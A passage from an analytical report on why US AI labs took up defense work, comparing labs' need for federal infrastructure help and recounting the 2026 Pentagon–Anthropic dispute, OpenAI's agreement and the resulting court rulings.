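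|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Its own Memphis campus, partly powered by gas turbines | 1 | July 2025 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, then also Stargate partners | 2 | January 2024 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Mainly Amazon and Google | 3 | June 2024 | 2 |
| Meta | Mainly its own data centers | 4 | November 2024 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's data centers | 5 | February 2025 | 4 |

The ranking is a judgment, and some places could change. OpenAI asked for far more than xAI did and had larger plans, but xAI comes first because an enforcement case could have shut down power it was already using. Meta might belong above Anthropic because it was also building new campuses.

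Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If $d$ is the difference between a lab's two ranks and $n$ is the number of labs, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. xAI's ranks differ by four and every other lab's by one, so the squared differences add up to 20 and the correlation is exactly zero.

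That zero is due to xAI. The other four labs moved in exactly the order of their need, which would happen by chance one time in 24. There are decent reasons to treat xAI as a special case. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, so it had no mature product to sell when OpenAI changed its policy. It was about two years old when it won its Pentagon contract, while Anthropic was about three when it opened Claude to the intelligence agencies. Musk also had other ways to stay in favor, since he was working for Trump in early 2025.

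Still, excluding xAI after seeing that it doesn't fit can easily create a false pattern. The perfect match among the other four labs also depends on dating Google's cooperation from 2025. If Google's record starts with Project Maven instead, the correlation is −0.2 among those four and −0.6 among all five. If xAI is included, Google's cooperation is dated from 2025 and OpenAI is ranked first for need, the correlation is 0.4, but a random order would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

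With five labs, a reasonable change to one or two ranks can turn a negative result into a positive one. The cases still count against the strong claim that a lab took up defense work only when it needed federal help with its own sites, because Anthropic and Meta are both counterexamples on the public record. But the cases don't rule out that the hope of help influenced OpenAI, and they can't be used to measure the size of any influence.

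OpenAI had already dropped the ban, recruited Nakasone and partnered with Anduril before its dependence on outside help with power grew in January 2025, when it launched Stargate after years of relying mainly on Microsoft. If that dependence was driving its defense work, the work should have picked up after the launch. The Los Alamos agreement came the same month as Stargate, but OpenAI already had a bioscience partnership there and had written the previous October that it hoped to do more with the national laboratories. Its Pentagon contract in July had the same ceiling as those of three other labs. OpenAI had been planning a large building program since 2023, so the timing doesn't rule out that it cooperated because it expected to need more help.

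### Why renting may have helped

Renting computing may have made defense work easier to start. Amazon and Microsoft already ran secure systems for government agencies, so a lab that worked with them could reach those agencies without building its own. Amazon hosted both of Anthropic's 2024 offerings. Lazzaro describes an August 2024 arrangement between Microsoft and Palantir to offer AI services, including OpenAI's GPT-4, in classified environments.

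If this explanation is right, labs with a big cloud partner should move early and a lab that builds alone should move late. The exchange account predicts the opposite, and it fits OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI less well. Google is the exception. It had its own cloud business and a team selling to the government, so it should have moved early, but it also had to abandon a public pledge, and its employees had revolted once before.

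### How far each lab went

By the end of 2025, Anthropic was more deeply involved in classified work than any other lab. Its Claude Gov models were already in use at "the highest level of U.S. national security" when it announced them in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025). Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier company to deploy models on classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) supports the first claim and reports that the Pentagon cleared xAI and OpenAI for classified systems only after its dispute with Anthropic began.

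The GPT-4 arrangement of August 2024 is weak evidence against this, because Microsoft was the supplier and the announcement shows only that agencies could get the service, not that they were using it. Either way, the lab that went furthest into classified work ranked in the middle for need and had no campus of its own to protect.

The result is different if "how far" means how much freedom a lab gave the military. Anthropic was willing to loosen its rules. In October 2025 it was planning to let defense customers use Claude for cyber operations with a human in the loop, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). But when the Pentagon asked that fall for "all lawful uses", Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal weapons that act without human oversight. xAI's agreement had few restrictions by early 2026, according to Understanding AI.

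The lab with the most to fear from regulators put very few limits on military use of its AI, while a lab with less to fear kept some restrictions. This is the best support for the exchange account in the comparison. But the founders' beliefs could explain the difference just as well, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company devoted to AI safety. Google also weakens the pattern, because it needed federal help least and still gave up its pledge on weapons.

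### Where the other explanations differ

A shortage of cash predicts nearly the same order of labs turning to defense work as a need for federal help does. In 2024 OpenAI was taking in more than $3 billion a year and spending about $7 billion. But defense work was unlikely to close that gap soon. Lazzaro cites a count of 83 active Pentagon contracts for generative AI in October 2024, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. Even the largest contract would have added only about 2 percent to a year of OpenAI's revenue, though OpenAI may have expected much bigger ones later. Revenue explains Meta's decision least well, because Meta gives Llama away.

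If competition led labs to copy one another, each should have moved soon after a rival did. Google's change of principles fits this pattern, since it came after announcements by Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta and Anthropic announced their defense partnerships three days apart, too close together for one to have been a response to the other.

If rivalry with China drove the labs toward defense work, they should have moved at about the same time, and they did. Between November 4, 2024, and February 4, 2025, four labs with very different needs announced new defense work or dropped a limit on it, and Meta and Google both gave international competition as a reason. Trump's election fell in the same three months, so some of the labs may have wanted to please the new administration. That motive can't explain Meta's announcement, which came the day before the vote, and it probably can't explain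 Anthropic's deal with two large contractors, which became public two days after the vote.

Growing government demand could also explain when the labs won defense contracts. If it was the main cause, they should have won them when the Pentagon was ready to buy, whether or not they had asked for federal help. In November 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that most commercial AI tools were not yet "technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles, The Intercept reported. The contracts awarded in July 2025 fit this explanation well. The Pentagon gave the same $200 million ceiling to OpenAI, which had spent a year asking for help with infrastructure, and to Google, which could build with its parent company's money.

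## What happened when a lab refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms, and Anthropic refused. The Trump administration then tried to bar the company from all federal work and from doing business with any military contractor. No official is known to have threatened its power, land or permits. If the administration was helping labs with these in return for cooperation, it now had an obvious reason to stop helping Anthropic, but Anthropic was getting very little of this help.

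### Two limits and a deadline

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

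Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to promise to respect both limits, but the company had no technical means to enforce them. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged drafts for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so limiting the department to "lawful" uses would not restrict it much. He also thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human oversight. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

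The Pentagon objected mainly to giving a company a say in how the military used its AI. An official quoted in Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* said the military wouldn't let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Officials also thought it impractical to ask a company to approve particular uses. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed this in December, saying the department could call them in real time to request an exception. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use", so Anthropic was by then asking to be exempted from a general rule.

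Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a statement that the government didn't dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars a company's products from defense contract work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat would have treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

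The next day the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude. A senior defense official had told Axios that week that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this", according to Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic*. On February 26 Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms.

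### The order to stop using Claude

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. He wrote that Anthropic would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company that did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if that activity had nothing to do with defense.

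Agencies obeyed within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Claude that day, and the Treasury and the State Department followed.

The Pentagon kept negotiating anyway. On March 2, Michael signed the memorandum justifying the designation. In it, he called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of its designation the same day.

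### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal for classified work on February 27. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are worded almost the same as Anthropic's limits.

But OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", the phrase at the center of Anthropic's dispute. Its contract forbids the military to let the model direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes department policy. OpenAI argues that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. It also runs the models only in the cloud, and it says an autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself.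 The models run with OpenAI's own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances oversee the work.

Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a senior foreign assistance official, wrote that OpenAI and xAI had taken the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". In a memo to employees, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". If Lewin is right about the offer, the labs disagreed about whether existing law was good enough. Anthropic's complaint was that the law had fallen behind, so a clause tied to existing law couldn't satisfy it. OpenAI partly conceded the point on March 2, when it added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans with personal data bought from companies.

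OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation. It said it signed because the military needs good models and somebody had to calm the dispute. It may also have wanted to win classified work that a rival was about to lose.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9.

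| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add harmful functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, plus extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |
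| Position in early December 2026 | Blocked permanently | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and issued a final ruling against most of them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, without first giving the company a chance to respond. Officials also failed to support their claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

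The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. Anthropic therefore remained barred from the Pentagon's contract work even while Lin's order protected it elsewhere.

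Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September ruling, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" the product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon had some grounds for worry. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) notes that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, which Lin discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

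Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law, she thought it should cover only similarly subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even a lawful one applied in good faith. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company, which might count as a risk under that reading because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

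The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought officials were punishing criticism. Katsas and Rao thought officials were reacting to a rejected contract term, since the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's views on AI safety for years. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals judges' view, because he demanded that Anthropic accept the term and said nothing about the company's publicity. The scale of the response fits Lin's account better, because a customer who can't agree on terms usually finds another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with that.

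On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

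For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. It had set a September 30 deadline to end all activity involving Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The rest of the government can still buy from the company, and parts of it want to. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic's cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, became available on December 1 to vetted public-sector security teams on Amazon's cloud for government customers.

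### What the government used and threatened

| Tool | Used or threatened | What Anthropic could lose | Connection to power, land or permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing Claude from the Pentagon | Used | Military customers | None |
| Order to all agencies | Used, then blocked in March | Civilian government customers | Energy agencies obeyed, as users of Claude |
| Supply-chain risk designations | Used; one still in force | Defense contractors' military work | None |
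| Ban on any business with military contractors | Announced, then blocked in March | Cloud suppliers, partners and private customers | Could have cut off its data centers |
| Defense Production Act | Threatened | The right to refuse the Pentagon's terms | Labs had asked for the same law to help them get power |
| Civil and criminal penalties | Threatened | Not specified | None stated |

Two of the agencies that stopped using Claude also make decisions about energy projects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, refused on February 28 to authorize a Claude model for its staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the landlord at Savannah River, paused work it was funding that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Both agencies acted as customers, and their actions are not known to have affected any license, lease or permit.

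The undisputed facts that Judge Lin set out include no threat by an official to Anthropic's power supply. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to tell the court about one, because it was trying to prove retaliation, and a threat unrelated to how the military uses Claude would have been some of its best evidence. An official could have pressured Amazon instead, and Amazon would have had less reason to disclose it.

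Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic was the closest the government came to attacking the company's infrastructure. Amazon and Google supplied most of Anthropic's computing, and both worked for the military. Read literally, the ban would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost their buildings, chips and electricity all at once, which would have done it far more harm than any refused permit.

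There is no sign that Hegseth had data centers in mind, and the formal notice a few days later covered only supplies for national security systems. Despite his wider ban, Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside Pentagon work, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Lin later called the ban a "secondary boycott" and found that no law allowed it. But for almost a month, Anthropic's main suppliers were under Hegseth's order to drop the company, and he hadn't needed any control over land or electricity to issue that order.

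The government can use the Defense Production Act both to help labs and to coerce them. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both suggested using the act to get data centers running sooner. By February 2026 Hegseth was threatening to use it to take away Anthropic's control over how the military used Claude. A lab that persuades the government to treat its data centers as vital to national defense also makes it easier for the government to claim a right to its models.

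### Anthropic's data centers after the dispute

The dispute doesn't seem to have slowed Anthropic's largest data center. Amazon's Indiana campus for the company passed 1 GW in March 2026, the month of the designation. But Amazon had arranged the site and its grid power long before February, so this shows only that the dispute didn't interrupt a nearly finished project. A new campus that needed a federal permit after the dispute would be a better test, and Anthropic isn't known to have had such a project waiting.

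Investors didn't lose confidence for long either. The appeals court noted reports that Anthropic's value had risen above $900 billion since the Pentagon excluded it. The company had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the dispute. Lin attributed its recovery partly to her order, which had restored the earlier position within a month.

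Anthropic was missing from two lists, which might suggest that the administration held a grudge. One was the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, first signed on March 4, the day Anthropic received its designation. It is unclear whether the White House invited Anthropic or whether Anthropic signed later. An invitation would have been awkward that week. But the pledge gave signers no permits or land, and Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon and Google, both signed.

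Anthropic was also missing from the Commerce Department's July list of companies that can send advanced chips to the UAE without a license, though it may not have applied. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and added that the company had "done what we asked" (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The next day, Michael replied on X that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

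Lutnick's remark matters because his department licenses chip exports and was told in 2025 to set up a financial support program for data centers. If the administration had wanted to punish Anthropic through infrastructure, it would probably have needed his help. He also implied that he trusted the company because it had complied with something, though he didn't say what. It can't have been the Pentagon's demand, which Anthropic was still fighting in court.

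### Why officials left power and land alone

Threatening Anthropic's power or land probably wouldn't have worked. Officials were angry enough to use supply-chain powers that, according to Anthropic, the government had never publicly aimed at an American company. They probably would have threatened its electricity too if they had thought that would make Amodei give in. Anthropic's main campus was on private land and drew power from the grid. It belonged to Amazon, which the Pentagon also relied on, so slowing the site would have hurt a military supplier before it hurt Anthropic.

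Officials may also not have needed to use permits as leverage, because their procurement tools were much faster. The president's post led to Claude's removal from some government systems the same afternoon. An agency can refuse a permit only if someone has applied for one and the agency has a reason connected with the project, and the applicant can challenge the refusal in court.

That explains February better than the rest of the year. Anthropic didn't give in to the procurement tools, and Lin blocked most of them on March 26. If officials had been holding back a threat to the company's infrastructure, they then had eight months to use it. Lin's order may have discouraged them, since another punishment for the same offense would have looked like more retaliation. Many officials had also stopped wanting to punish the company. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually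 good at finding security flaws, and White House officials were soon discussing how to work with it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, started using Mythos while the Pentagon's ban was in force.

The remaining possibility is that this kind of threat works only on labs with something specific to lose, such as a federal lease or a disputed permit, and Anthropic had neither. If Halden, the invented company on the airfield, had refused the same terms under a lease like the one drafted for Oak Ridge, its lawyers would have had to consider whether the landlord would soon claim an emergency and end the lease. Hegseth had already claimed an "urgent national security interest" when he designated Anthropic. Under Biden's unused lease clause, the Pentagon could even have argued that Halden had already promised access to its model.

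xAI is the nearest real example. It accepted the Pentagon's terms, and in June the Justice Department supported it in the lawsuit over its turbines, partly because the Pentagon relied on AI tools. Had xAI refused, the government could have hurt it just by staying out of the case.

Three weeks after OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, the Energy Department gave the Portsmouth site to SB Energy, in which OpenAI had invested. OpenAI, too, now had more to lose from a dispute like Anthropic's. The award was probably not a reward for signing, since the project was tied to a trade deal with Japan and must have been in preparation for much longer than three weeks.

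The last two explanations fit together, and both seem better than the idea that the government's control over infrastructure is generally weak. Officials used the power they had over Anthropic as a customer, which was to stop buying and to frighten other buyers.

Because Anthropic had little federal help to lose, its case is limited evidence about whether there is an explicit exchange of help for cooperation. Suppose, for illustration, that officials running such an exchange would punish a refusal through power, land or permits 80 percent of the time if the lab had a federal lease, and 20 percent of the time if it had as little to lose as Anthropic. Suppose also that they would never do so if help and cooperation merely had a common cause. If a lab with a lease refused and kept it, the odds of an exchange relative to a common cause would then fall by 80 percent. Anthropic's experience lowers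 them by only 20 percent.

### What other labs may have learned

Other labs may have learned from this case to cooperate, even though nobody interfered with Anthropic's electricity supply. A chief executive who saw the government target a company's suppliers and customers over two contract terms could reasonably conclude that it would use any other leverage it had. A lab waiting for a federal lease would then have a reason to agree to the Pentagon's terms even if nobody threatened it.

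People in the industry did describe this fear. Trade associations told Lin that their members worried about being treated the same way without any findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate. In October, Anthropic similarly argued to the appeals court that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). Anthropic and these supporters had reason to stress the danger, but Henderson gave much the same warning from the bench.

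The labs' behavior is harder to interpret. OpenAI signed within hours of Trump's order, as either a frightened company or an ambitious competitor might. It didn't give up its three stated limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated them all in principles it published in July. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and several technology trade groups filed others. If the companies were relying on employees and trade groups to speak for them, they may be more nervous than they look.

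A lab could also have drawn more encouraging conclusions. Anthropic refused, kept its limits, won one of its two cases and grew. Within two months of the ban, the White House was talking to it about Mythos. A lab with a model that the government badly wants can apparently survive a refusal, although a weaker lab might not. If Lin is right that officials were punishing criticism, labs may learn to negotiate quietly, which would affect what they say in public more than what they agree to do for the military.

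OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all taken up defense work or opened their models to it by the summer of 2025, so fear of the treatment Anthropic received in 2026 can't explain why they started. It could help explain the terms they accept from now on, especially at OpenAI, which signed its lease at Portsmouth six months after seeing what happened to Anthropic.
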